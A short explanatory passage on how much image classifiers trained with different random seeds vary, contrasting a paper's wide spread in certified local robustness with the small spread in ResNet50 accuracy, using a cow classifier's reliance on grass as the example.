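Cow classifiers trained with different random seeds may rely on grass to different degrees even if their accuracy is similar. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how often a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the model's label. Across ten seeds, this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst models. The paper contrasts this with earlier results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 seeds. Reliance on grass could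 vary widely, as certified robustness did, or very little, as accuracy did, so the tester has to retrain the cow classifier a few times to find out.
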